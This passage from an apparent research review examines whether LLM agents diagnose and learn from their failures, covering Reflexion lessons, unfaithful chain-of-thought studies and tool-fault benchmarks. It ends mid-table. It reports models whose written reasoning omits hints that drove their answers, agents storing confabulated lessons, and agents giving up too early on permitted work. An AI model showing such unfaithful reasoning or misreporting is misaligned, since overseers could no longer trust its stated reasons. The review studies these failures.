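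A side experiment used the environments of the original Reflexion paper with GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the agent without memory went from 36 percent after one trial to 50 percent after five, while the agent with lessons ended at 49 percent. In the original experiment, blind retries had solved none of the questions that the agent failed the first time. The value of a lesson depends on how well blind retries do, which can vary a lot between setups.

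On 134 ALFWorld tasks, the agent's final score was 76.1 percent with lessons and 74.6 percent without. Each version solved tasks that the other missed, 15 with lessons and 13 without. When the scaffold randomly withheld the lessons from a quarter of the retries, the agent solved 81.3 percent, though the gain over the other two scores could be chance. Mixing the two makes sense if lessons are sometimes right and sometimes lead the agent to repeat the same mistake.

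Lessons made these agents less repetitive, the opposite of anchoring. In the ALFWorld runs that mixed the two kinds of retry, the agent exactly repeated a failed series of actions in about 11 percent of retries with lessons and 38 percent of those without. A short description of what went wrong seems to anchor the model less than a complete failed program, which is easy to copy. None of the exact repeats in the whole experiment succeeded, but most of the changed attempts failed too.

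Bai and colleagues also tried a method that considers several possible explanations for a failure. After each failure, the model proposes alternative plans and divides the remaining trials among them. In one WebShop task, the agent had to buy a foundation in a particular shade. It selected the right shade, but the purchase failed. With five trials left, the model assigned three to finding a different product for sensitive skin, two to checking the current product's options, and none to repeating the purchase. The next trial chose the same shade in a different product and succeeded.

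This looks like means-end flexibility, since the agent kept what the customer wanted and changed the product. The method beat blind retrying in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, although the intervals for GLM-4.7-FlashX include zero. These results are better evidence for informed retrying than the Reflexion results, but unequal token use weakens both.

### Advice that fits the task but not the failure

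An agent that clearly beats blind retrying with equal compute has not necessarily learned from its failure. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, showed this with a simulated robot arm that had to lift and stack cubes. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights wrote the control programs. When one failed, an ordinary program classified the failure and added prewritten advice to the next prompt, such as that the robot must grasp an object before lifting it. The model then wrote a new program without seeing the old one.

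Starting from the same 252 failures, the model succeeded within five retries in 85.3 percent of cases with this advice and in 68.3 percent without it. Informed retrying still led by nearly 15 points when both methods had the same total number of tokens, including the prompts.

Aphale and Singh then replaced the advice with advice for a different kind of failure on the same task, and the model recovered in 86.1 percent of cases. It recovered at the same rate when given a single fixed piece of advice for each task, whatever had gone wrong. A difference of about six points in either direction is within the statistical uncertainty, but they found no sign that the advice had to match the failure. The model apparently benefited from being reminded how to do the task.

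The prompt could have included the reminder from the start. On 700 new scenes, a prompt with the fixed advice nearly doubled the first-attempt success rate, from 19.3 to 36.9 percent, though the wording of the main instruction also changed. After six attempts, this version had solved slightly more scenes than the version that added advice only after a failure and matched it to that failure.

This could also explain part of DEPS's improvement in Minecraft. Its explanations accumulated in the prompt, and a sentence such as "iron ore requires a stone pickaxe" would help any agent make iron tools, whether or not it had just failed because it lacked that pickaxe. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to give DEPS true explanations from other failures on the same task.

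Informed retrying sometimes did worse than blind retrying. In one task, the robot had to pick up a nut by its rim, but the standard advice was to grasp objects at the centre. Recovery fell to 82.5 percent with this advice, compared with 97.5 percent for blind retrying. When the model wrote its own critiques instead of receiving ready-made advice, it recovered in 56.0 percent of cases, compared with 70.6 percent for blind retrying in the same earlier run.

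### Tests on newer models

No published study seems to compare informed and blind retrying on the strongest models of late 2026 while matching attempts, tokens, temperature and checker. Most of the controlled experiments use small or old models, which researchers can run thousands of times at little cost. The LEAF experiments used Claude Opus 5.5, but they showed the value of a diagnosis that the researchers supplied.

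The closest relevant result is in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026). Language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, wrote rules for an agent that had to visit several places on a grid without hitting a moving obstacle. The agent's moves sometimes slipped sideways. A separate program calculated whether the rules were safe enough. If they weren't, it reported where the agent was most likely to get into trouble, which rule was responsible and how risky each move was, but never which move was best.

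Arya and colleagues found that rules written with feedback from a checking program passed the check on more grids than rules from independent restarts. In one case, the agent's chance of avoiding the obstacle was as low as 19 percent, when 70 percent was required. The program's report showed that one rule allowed a move that could slip into the obstacle's path, and the model's next version excluded all such moves from that rule on every map. The model had to turn one dangerous position into a general restriction, which is more than copying a named ingredient, although the checking program had already done much of the diagnosis.

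### Why the results differ

Model strength explains some of the disagreement. A weak model tends to start from a bad program and stay close to it, so blind retrying works better. A stronger model starts closer to a solution and can make better use of an error message, but it also does better when it starts afresh. Olausson and colleagues found that the chances of repairing a program and of writing a correct new one rise together as tasks get easier, and that it is hard to predict which will be higher. In the robot experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model recovered from 52 of 55 failures on the stacking task with or without advice, so there was almost nothing left for advice to improve. Strength also doesn't explain why lessons hurt GLM-4.7-FlashX in WebShop, since it had the best blind-retrying score of the three models there.

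The quality of the feedback matters too. GPT-4 made much better repairs with human explanations than with its own, and it solved far more Blocksworld puzzles when it knew which step had failed. In graph colouring, knowing which two points clashed didn't help. One likely reason is that a plan is often sound up to its first bad step, so the model can keep the beginning and change what follows. Recolouring one point to remove a clash, however, can easily create another. Arimbur found a similar contrast in code. Models repaired about 77 percent of errors involving an undefined name, where the error message practically contains the repair, but only 45 percent of those where the program ran and gave the wrong answer.

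The value of a diagnosis also depends on how many answers are possible and how many of them are right. An agent with a checker hardly needs a diagnosis when it has only three labels to choose from, or whenever a blind attempt has a fair chance of success, because a few more tries will usually be enough. If the chance is one in a thousand, eight blind attempts will almost always fail. With a hint that raises the chance to 5 percent per attempt, eight attempts would produce a success about a third of the time.

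Informed retrying should therefore have its largest advantage on hard problems, if the model understands the hint. Some evidence supports this. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from repair on APPS overall, but on the competition-level problems its success rate was up to 34 percent higher, in relative terms, than with the same number of blind samples. However, when İşcan's much smaller models retried problems they had already failed eight times, the best feedback only matched starting again.

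## Are the diagnoses true, and do repairs depend on them?

An agent can misdiagnose its failure and still succeed, as the DEPS agent did when it blamed the lack of a crafting table it already had. It can also diagnose the failure correctly and then ignore the diagnosis. A success rate therefore doesn't show whether the explanation is correct, whether the next attempt follows it, or whether a different explanation would have led to a different attempt. If an agent works out new means from its diagnosis, all three should usually be true.

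### Lessons about the wrong object

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined old logs of a Reflexion agent on 134 ALFWorld tasks. The agent wrote at least one lesson on 50 of them. To find the tasks where its lessons had stopped changing, they calculated a reflection repetition rate:

rate = (lessons after the first that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all lessons − 1)

A near copy is a lesson whose text scores at least 0.85 for similarity to an earlier lesson, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rate of near copies was at least one half on 16 of the 50 tasks.

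The agent wrote 121 lessons on those 16 tasks, and none named the object the task was about. One task was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine. All 14 lessons for that task were about a tomato and a microwave, although the agent received the correct task again at the start of every trial. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, meaning that the agent stores a false account of its situation and keeps acting on it despite contrary evidence.

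A result of zero out of 121 is suspicious. Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from the name of each task's folder, so if the folders and logs didn't match, lessons from a tomato task would look like false memories of a mug task. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. One table lists how many trials the original agent took to solve each of the 16 tasks, from 2 to 14, but its bottom row lists none of them as solved.

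Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 tasks with the memory wiped before every trial. The agent solved two in one trial each, compared with seven and eight trials in the original logs, and failed the other 14 within its limit of ten trials. They conclude that the lessons had done harm on those two tasks. That is possible, but a Reflexion agent has no lessons on its first trial, so if the reruns succeeded on their first trial, wiping the memory cannot have been the reason.

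Better lessons did not help much. In another version, an ordinary program searched the record for repeated commands and commands that had returned "Nothing happens", then added them to the prompt for the next lesson. The share of lessons naming the right object rose to 86 percent, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10, but the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks. The new prompt also restated the task, so naming the right object did not require diagnosing the failure.

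The logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chat model. The slightly newer GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its lessons but solved only two tasks. So better models may avoid the crudest kind of false lesson, which names the wrong object, without helping the agent recover more often.

Subtler errors can persist in the same way. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that could not get a piece of paper to work in a text-based simulation and concluded that it was using the wrong name or command for it. The agent had already picked up a recipe using a shortened name, which was evidence against a naming problem. The recipe also included the operation the agent needed, mixing. The agent's memory grew to nine entries, but none suggested mixing.

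*Agent-Reflex* (2026) points out that when a tool returns a result that is wrong but looks normal, nothing in the prompt contradicts the failed plan, so the model's critique tends to restate the plan. On the longest tasks in that study, the model did worse with Reflexion than without it.

### Scoring a diagnosis separately from success

Researchers need an answer key to score diagnoses directly. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides one for 1,821 recorded attempts in six environments, including ALFWorld, text adventures and simulated shopping. Two language models marked where and why each agent went wrong, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the most serious failures.

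A model taking the test reads a record and answers whether anything went wrong that is worth addressing, at which steps it went wrong, and why. The model is given the correct steps before it answers the last question, so it can score well on diagnosis even if it would have identified the wrong steps itself.

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B answered the first question correctly about 94 percent of the time, which takes little skill because most records contain a failure. When given the correct steps, GPT-4.1 chose the right category of failure 56 percent of the time and Qwen3-32B 45 percent. Each model got through all three stages without help on fewer than 30 percent of the records.

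The second half of BenchTrace tests whether experience of a failure changes what an agent does. The agent first learns from a record containing a certain kind of mistake, sometimes followed by unrelated records. It then takes over another attempt just before the same kind of mistake occurred. The failure avoidance rate is the share of cases where the agent does not make that mistake. This rate can show learning that is not visible in the task score. In the text adventures, the scores of the different agent designs were within 2 points of each other, but their avoidance rates differed by more than 10 points.

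For mistakes made in a single step, such as ignoring a warning, agents avoided the later mistake in 48.5 percent of cases when the model had diagnosed the earlier one correctly at all three stages, and in 37.3 percent otherwise. By a rough calculation from the published figures, they avoided it in about 21 percent of cases when the model had found the right steps but got the cause wrong, compared with about 40 percent when it had not found the right steps at all. Huang, Cheng and colleagues suggest that finding the step without the cause may mislead the agent.

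This is the best available evidence that true diagnoses go with better behaviour, but it is a correlation across very different tasks. An agent with no lessons avoided the mistake 15 percent of the time in ALFWorld and 58 percent in the shopping tasks. If failures are easier to diagnose in some environments than in others, that could produce much of the gap. The diagnostic answers were also separate from the lessons the agents stored. Reflexion's lessons made little difference with Qwen3-32B, raising avoidance in ALFWorld from 15.4 to 16.1 percent.

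### When the next attempt repeats the fault

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write new trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed an obvious wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing test question. When a question failed, the model wrote an explanation of the failure and advice for itself, then tried again.

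The average share of valid questions rose from 23 to 44 percent. But when a second attempt failed, it had the same kind of fault as the first in 85 percent of cases. In one example, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, reasoning incorrectly that it did not appear in the published tests. On the second attempt, the model justified the same choice and used the riddle again.

The 85 percent covers only second attempts that failed, which the models made in four different ways. As a share of all second attempts, the figure is closer to 60 percent. A few kinds of fault were also very common, so many repeats would have happened by chance. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that random draws from the same mix of faults would have matched 75 percent of the time. The evidence that the models failed to follow the advice is therefore that faults repeated about 11 points more often than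 this estimate, and that simply asking for replacements did as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. The third, a full explanation, did somewhat better.

The text of a failed action can make very small models more likely to repeat that action. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on simulated office tools, such as a calendar and a contact list. When a command fails, most scaffolds add the command and its error message to the prompt. Gumaan measured how likely each model was to write the same command again.

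Let *C* be the prompt before the failed command *a*, and let π be the probability that the model writes *a* next. Adding the command and its error message changes the log-probability by

log π(*a* | *C*, *a*, error) − log π(*a* | *C*).

Gumaan split this change into two parts by also testing a neutral reply, which acknowledged the command without revealing whether it had worked:

- copying: log π(*a* | *C*, *a*, neutral) − log π(*a* | *C*)
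- learning of the failure: log π(*a* | *C*, *a*, error) − log π(*a* | *C*, *a*, neutral)

The two parts add up to the total. If the error message discouraged repetition, the second would be clearly negative.

With the office tools, the error had a slightly positive effect on the chance of repeating the failed command. In a second test, on repairing Python programs, the effect was slightly negative, so the models did respond to the error, but the effect of copying was many times larger. Copying accounted for 83 percent of the total effect. With the office tools, the average chance of choosing the failed command from four candidates rose from 6 percent before the failure to 54 percent after it. Copying gives a mechanism for the anchoring that Verma found in small code models.

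Replacing the failed command with a short description of the error removed about three quarters of the effect. An instruction not to repeat failed commands had no measurable effect on this probability. When one of the models worked through 24 tasks by itself, blocking failed commands cut exact repeats from 31 to 8 percent of its failed actions. The model solved no more tasks, however, so an agent can repeat itself less without getting better at finding another way.

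The larger models in each family copied less, and Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters, so these numbers should not be applied to today's leading agents. But they show that a repeated action is poor evidence that a model failed to register the error.

### Swapping the explanation

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether different lessons would lead to different behaviour. They altered the experience that four agent designs had stored from earlier tasks, which included full records of successful attempts and short written lessons. They scrambled the records or swapped in records from unrelated tasks. They garbled the lessons or replaced them with irrelevant lessons or meaningless symbols.

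Damaging the records usually lowered the agents' success rates a lot, while damaging the lessons mostly made little difference. One design, ReasoningBank, stores only lessons, so its agent had no richer records to draw attention away from them. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with symbols hardly lowered it. The agent seems to have benefited from having something in that part of the prompt, regardless of its content. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns with stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

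The paper gives several reasons: many lessons were too vague to guide an action, the models gave more weight to the immediate context, and the models' existing knowledge was enough for some tasks. On two sets of exam-style questions, changing the lessons had about as much effect as changing the records.

These lessons came from other tasks, though, and a diagnosis of the attempt that just failed can be much more specific. The experiments also relied mainly on success rates, so they could have missed changes in an agent's actions that did not affect its score. Specific information can make a large difference, as the hidden causes did in LEAF. The content of an explanation probably matters most when it gives the model definite information it lacked. Much of what agents write about their own failures contains no such information.

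Newer agents may not need a separate diagnosis step. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) tested a coding agent on 110 engineering simulations, with and without an instruction to reflect on its files before running them. It completed 106 either way. That left almost no room for improvement, and reflecting before a run is different from diagnosing a failure after one. But the researchers' explanation, that the agent already rereads and checks its work without being told to, is plausible. If so, the diagnosis that matters may happen in the model's ordinary reasoning.

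### Whether stated reasoning drives the output

Many models now write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what led to the answer, and they have plenty of evidence that it is often unfaithful.

The usual test of whether a chain of thought is faithful is to plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it when it changes the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews research in which reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned such hints less than 20 percent of the time, though they were more faithful than other models. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases where a model makes an error in its written steps and reaches the right answer without correcting the error in writing, so the answer must have come partly from computation that the text left out. Unfaithful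 reasoning also appears without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which models answered yes both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X.

Some researchers dispute what the hint tests prove. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a chain of thought that omits an influential hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Faithfulness varies with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) similarly reports that written reasoning influenced the answer more in harder problems and in models trained to reason, while larger models without such training often bypassed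 it.

Unlike a chain of thought, a diagnosis of a failure in Reflexion or Voyager is written by a model that sees only the record the scaffold gives it, not the computation that produced the bad action. When the model writes that it went to the wrong desk because it had forgotten where the lamp was, it is interpreting a transcript, and another model given that transcript would have the same evidence. There is no reason to treat such a statement as an introspective report.

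The research on faithfulness applies more directly to the next step, from diagnosis to new plan. A model can probably add a furnace to a Minecraft recipe without writing out its reasoning first, so its explanation of the failure may be true and still have no effect on the new plan. The plan is more likely to depend on the written reasoning when the repair takes several steps of inference.

*Position* (2026) describes a way to test a model's explanation of its behaviour. The method changes the factor given as decisive in the chain of thought and checks whether the behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose an agent says it is switching to the gas stove because the power is out. An experimenter could restore the power, leave everything else alone and see whether the agent goes back to the microwave. If it still uses the stove, the power cut was probably not its reason.

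### When the recipes are wrong

A correct diagnosis may come from the model's memory of ordinary Minecraft rather than from the failure. Cases where that memory is wrong help to show which source the model used.

In *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Its knowledge of the game had many gaps, and it left out some ingredients and made up items. After each subgoal, the agent learned only whether the attempt had succeeded. One version then showed the model the failed attempt and the confirmed recipes of similar items, and asked it to correct itself.

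The model's attempts to get an iron nugget show how this went wrong. A nugget requires an iron ingot, and the agent was carrying two. The model's original plan was to mine the nugget from the ground, with iron ore and a crafting table as the required ingredients. After this failed, its diagnosis was that the agent had no iron ore or diamond ore, although the inventory in the prompt listed two pieces of iron ore. It then chose mining again, and when prompted for a new list of ingredients, it generated the same list as before.

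In Lee and colleagues' own agent, XENON, an ordinary program makes the corrections. For each item, the program counts how often mining, crafting and smelting have succeeded and failed, and rules out an action once its failures exceed its successes by two. If it rules out all three, it treats the ingredients as wrong and instead uses those of items with similar names that the agent has already obtained. If several such revisions fail, it treats the item as one that may not exist and removes it from other recipes. Whenever the agent obtains an item, the program records what the agent used up to get it.

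Each agent's score was the share of 67 target items whose requirements it had learned correctly. In two graphical versions of the game, the self-correction agent levelled off at about 0.4, the same score as an agent that never corrected its recipes. XENON reached about 0.6 in one version and 0.9 in the other.

They then changed the rules in a text-only version, giving some items different ingredients, different actions or both. The table gives the scores after 3,000 steps under the ordinary rules and the most heavily altered ones.

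| Ingredients corrected by | Actions corrected by | Ordinary rules | New ingredients | New actions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Program | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Program | Model | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Program | Nobody | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Model | Program | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Nobody | Program | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Nobody | Nobody | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

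The action results most clearly suggest that the model relied on prior knowledge. Under the ordinary rules, self-correction raised the score from 0.84 to 0.93. When the right action was unexpected, self-correction did not raise the score, even though the model wrote an analysis of each failure before choosing again. There were only three actions, so trying each in turn would have found the right one.

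The model did somewhat better with ingredients. Under the altered rules, its corrections raised the score from 0.13 to 0.30, a larger gain than under the ordinary rules. It may have inferred something from its failures, or it may have adapted the confirmed recipes in its prompt. The program did far better than the model, so an agent could discover the new rules from pass or fail signals alone.

Lee and colleagues also tried a cooking game, where self-correction worked well. The agent had to turn an instruction such as "fry the pepper" into an action the game accepted, such as cooking the pepper on the stove. It completed 75 percent of the games with self-correction, compared with 9 percent without correction and 100 percent with XENON. Like most people, a language model can probably guess that frying involves a stove. The contrast suggests that a failure can prompt this model to try another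 familiar answer, but rarely leads it to replace a familiar answer with an unfamiliar one.

A 7-billion-parameter model is weak by current standards, and a stronger one might at least try the three actions in turn. XENON also had an advantage because it was designed for worlds with a few actions and fixed recipes. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely found the hidden causes in LEAF, but those were physical traps in robot tasks. Testing leading models on altered recipes would better show whether they infer new rules or recall old ones.

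### False explanations that help

A false explanation can come with a useful fact, as in the desk-lamp example. It can also change the next attempt simply by altering the prompt.

This variety can stop helping if the agent keeps the same explanation of its failure. When Bai and colleagues always showed GPT-4o-mini its lessons in ALFWorld, its success rate stopped rising after the third of six trials. In one of their shopping tasks, an agent with a stored lesson failed all six trials, while an agent without one tried a different product and succeeded on the second.

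A false statement can also help directly. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, studied a method in which a model reads an assessment of some answers, explains how they could be better and rewrites the general instructions for the next round. The method resembles Reflexion, but its advice has to work for a whole set of problems. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on problems that included puzzles about who is lying. In these puzzles, the correct answer for a character is occasionally "unknown" because the clues do not settle whether that character is lying.

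In one run, the model answered "unknown" for every character in a puzzle. A second model, acting as critic, wrongly classified all three characters as telling the truth, although the clues left one of them undecided. This error led to feedback that such puzzles always have definite answers, and then to new instructions never to accept "unknown" too soon, because the puzzles were "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers".

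These instructions worked unusually well. Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight parts separately and found that the part with the false claim accounted for the improvement. The model had been answering "unknown" far too often, and a flat ban corrected this better than a true statement did. Feedback based on the real answers usually led to milder advice, such as trying several approaches first, and the model often still gave up early.

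Melcer and colleagues also gave the method deliberately wrong answers to learn from, and found no significant loss of accuracy on any of their three sets of problems. A real gradient calculated from wrong answers would push a network in the wrong direction, so this result counts against comparing the method to gradients. Shinn and colleagues made the same comparison for Reflexion's lessons. Melcer and colleagues think the method mostly produces general advice about format and thoroughness, which does not depend on any particular mistake. Aphale and Singh's robot arm similarly benefited from advice meant for a different failure.

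So a false diagnosis can still help an agent recover. This is more than blind retrying, since the diagnosis changed the outcome, but it is a fragile way of choosing means. The ban on "unknown" works only while that answer is rare. If half the puzzles had that answer, the ban would produce wrong answers, whereas an agent that had understood its mistake could adjust.

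## Does the response fit the kind of failure?

An agent that works out why it failed should respond differently to different causes. Researchers can test this without relying on the agent's explanations by breaking a tool or a step in a known way, so that they know the right response in advance. Engineers call this fault injection. Inner Monologue used an early version of it in its kitchen tests by making the robot's skills fail, but it measured only whether the robot finished its task.

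Suppose an assistant has to look up tomorrow's weather in Beijing and email it to a colleague, and an experimenter breaks the weather tool. If the tool returns "Service Temporarily Unavailable" and would work on the next call, the assistant should call it again. If the tool returns "Tool Permanently Removed", the assistant should use another weather service. If the assistant has no other source, it should stop and tell the user that it could not get the forecast, and it should not email a made-up one.

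A program that resends every failed request a few times succeeds only when the fault is transient. A program that follows a list of fallbacks could pass in all three situations, but nobody gives the agent such a list, so it would at least have had to work out which tools could replace the broken one.

### ToolMaze

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that agents carry out with simulated software tools, such as currency converters and booking systems. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds:

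- **Transient error.** The tool returns a message such as "Too Many Requests" and works on the next call.
- **Permanent error.** The tool returns a message such as "Tool Not Found" every time.
- **Transient wrong data.** The first call returns a result that looks normal but is false, such as Tokyo's weather for Beijing or a negative price. Later calls return the truth.
- **Permanent wrong data.** Every call returns a false result.

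Zhu and colleagues had a language model write the false results, with instructions to make them detectable by common sense.

The tasks also differ in what the agent can do about a permanent fault. In a quarter of them there is no workaround, and the agent should stop. In another quarter it can replace one tool with an equivalent one or with several that together do the same job. In the third group it has to replace a whole sequence of tools with another, and in the last it faces several such choices in one long task. When there are alternatives, the scaffold breaks whichever one the agent tries first and leaves the others working, so the agent cannot avoid the fault by luck.

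The benchmark has three measures. The success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes, or correctly abandons. The recovery rate covers only runs in which the agent met the fault, and is the share in which it dealt with the fault correctly, even if it later failed at something else. The recovery cost of a run is

1 − (*c** / max(*c*, *c**)) × *s*,

where *c* is the number of tool calls the agent made from the fault to the end, *c** is the smallest number that would have been enough, and *s* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that succeeds with six calls where three would do has a cost of 0.5.

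Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with two prompts. The standard prompt told the agent to complete every part of the task and did not mention faults. The warning prompt said that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and that other combinations of tools might work. It told the agent to check whether results made sense, and to stop and report the problem if nothing worked. The table gives recovery rates (in percent) with the warning prompt for the four models with the best overall scores and for all nine. Three of the GPT-5.5 figures are calculated from the averages.

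| Model | Transient error | Permanent error | Transient wrong data | Permanent wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 | 53 | 55 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85 | 44 | 65 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 | 39 | 30 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90 | 48 | 29 | 22 |
| Average of all nine | 81 | 38 | 28 | 18 |

A fixed retry rule would recover from nearly every transient error and no permanent one. The models recovered from some permanent errors, so they were not just retrying. But they did much better when retrying was enough.

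The average recovery cost was higher for permanent wrong data, where it exceeded 0.7, than for transient errors. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of many unnecessary calls. However, every failed run has a recovery cost of 1, so failing more often also raises the average.

They also compared the six open-weight models, whose sizes are public. With each tenfold increase in parameters, success without faults rose by about 18 points and recovery by only 5. They conclude that recovery is a distinct ability that does not come automatically with scale. Six models from several developers are weak evidence for a trend, but the gap between the two increases is large.

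### Stopping and finding another way

The strongest models were good at replacing a single tool but much worse at the other responses to a permanent error. The next table shows how often they recovered from permanent errors, in percent, by what the task required. The agents received a warning only in the second column.

| Model | Stop | Stop, with warning | Replace one tool | Replace a sequence | Several choices |
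|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 80 | 64 | 17 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 86 | 65 | 11 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 26 | 50 | 23 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 45 | 68 | 38 | 30 |

The low scores for replacing a sequence are some of the best evidence against flexible replanning in these models. The agent could read in the error message that the tool was gone, so it did not have to discover the cause. These tasks were also not much harder in general. Without a fault, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 79 percent of them, compared with 81 percent of the tasks where one tool could be replaced, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 74 percent of each. The models had difficulty putting together a different sequence of steps when the usual one no longer worked, whereas replacing one weather service with another takes little more than reading the list of tools.

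The scores for stopping are harder to interpret. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) reused these tasks in *Same Error, Different Recovery* and explained how the benchmark scores them. When there is no alternative, the agent passes only if it calls no other tool after the broken one. It fails if it carries on with a part of the task that doesn't need the broken tool, and its score doesn't depend on whether it tells the user anything. The standard prompt also forbade the agent to skip any part of the task, so some agents that failed to stop may have been following instructions.

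With the warning, which explicitly permits stopping, GPT-5.5 stopped correctly in 86 percent of cases, compared with 19 percent without it. A sentence in a prompt does not give a model a new ability, so GPT-5.5 must already have been able to recognise a dead end. But the warning did not help it find longer workarounds. GPT-5.5 replaced a sequence of tools in 11 percent of cases without the warning and only 5 percent with it. The warning may have made it stop too early, in which case part of its high score for stopping came from a greater readiness to give up.

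The warning also helped the models recover from wrong data much more often. In the transient cases, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's recovery rate from 8 to 55 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5 to 30 percent. Without a warning, the models mostly accepted any result in the right format. This could be due more to unfamiliarity with the test than to inability, since a working weather service hardly ever returns the wrong city, and an agent that doubted every result would get little done.

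The warned scores are better evidence of what a model can do, while the unwarned scores are better evidence of what it does by default. In ordinary use, an agent isn't told that its tools are about to fail, although a developer could add a general warning to every prompt.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not always make even a simple retry. Without the warning, it recovered from only 60 percent of the transient errors. In one failure that Zhu and colleagues show, an agent calls a date converter once, gets an error and abandons the tool, although a second call would have worked. This behavior fits the retrying interpretation as badly as it fits the means-end one.

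The four models were among the strongest available in the first half of 2026, and all have since been overtaken. Their successors may well do better, particularly if developers have trained them on broken tools.

### When the action worked but the confirmation was lost

An agent can also receive an error after an action that succeeded. Suppose it asks a payment service to charge a customer $1,200. The service makes the charge, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the agent sees a timeout. If the agent sends the request again, the customer pays twice.

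In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 simulated office workflows, including wire transfers, emergency pager calls and database changes. They ran each workflow twice from the same starting point, once with the fault and once without, and calculated the recovery rate only from cases where the agent had succeeded without the fault. That way, an agent that could not do the task did not count as failing to recover.

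The simplest recovery method tested resends a failed request up to three times. It duplicated the action in 66 percent of trials with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51 percent with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The models completed about 80 percent of the workflows when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 21 and 22 percent of the cases they could otherwise complete.

When the fault occurred before the action took effect, the same retry rule recovered in 78 percent of cases and caused no duplicates in workflows the agents could otherwise complete. The agent may see a timeout whether the fault occurs before or after the action takes effect. Whether it should resend the request depends on whether the customer has already paid, which it can't tell from the error message.

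The lost confirmation is a useful test because it distinguishes an agent that keeps trying until it gets a success message from one that tries to bring about a result in the world. In most experiments on replanning, the two behave alike. An agent whose goal is for the customer to have paid once should check the account before doing anything else, and stop if the charge is there.

Sah and colleagues also tried a rule that checks whether an action has taken effect before resending it. On four workflows where they could compare faults at different moments, this rule recovered in 75 percent of cases after a lost confirmation, against 43 percent for plain resending. When the fault interrupted an action halfway, plain resending never worked, and checking first worked in 26 percent of cases. All of those successes came from one workflow, where the check showed that a new version of a service was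 already running, and the rule went on to send traffic to it. In another workflow, checking was not enough because the interruption had left a lock on a set of files and the agent had no permitted way to remove it.

In an earlier run with smaller models, the checking rule recovered in every workflow that the agents could do at all. But it could look up the result in only some of those workflows, and in the rest, such as the payments, it just did not resend the request. The action had always gone through in this test, so not resending was always right, and a rule that never resends would have done as well. A fairer test would include both lost confirmations and requests that never arrived.

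These results are stronger evidence about scaffolds than about models. A fixed rule triggered the repeat payment request, so the experiment did not show whether Gemini 3.8 Flash would have checked the account if it had made the choice itself. The most effective remedy also required no reasoning from the model. When every service used a label to detect and ignore repeated requests, the agents recovered in 97 percent of cases and duplicated nothing.

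### The same error in a different place

Woo and colleagues asked whether a model responds to the content of an error message or to the way it arrives. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as looking up a flight or a parcel, and tested each with three kinds of error. The model had to repeat the call after a transient error, change a value named in the message after a fixable error, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable error, such as a refusal of access.

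Agents normally receive an error as the result of the failed tool call. In a second version, the researchers removed the failed call and its result from the conversation. They added a note after the user's request that described the call and gave the same error text. The table shows the percentage of the time that five of the models took the right next step when neither version included advice.

| Model | Repeat, usual place | Correct, usual place | Stop, usual place | Repeat, note | Correct, note | Stop, note |
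|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 60 |
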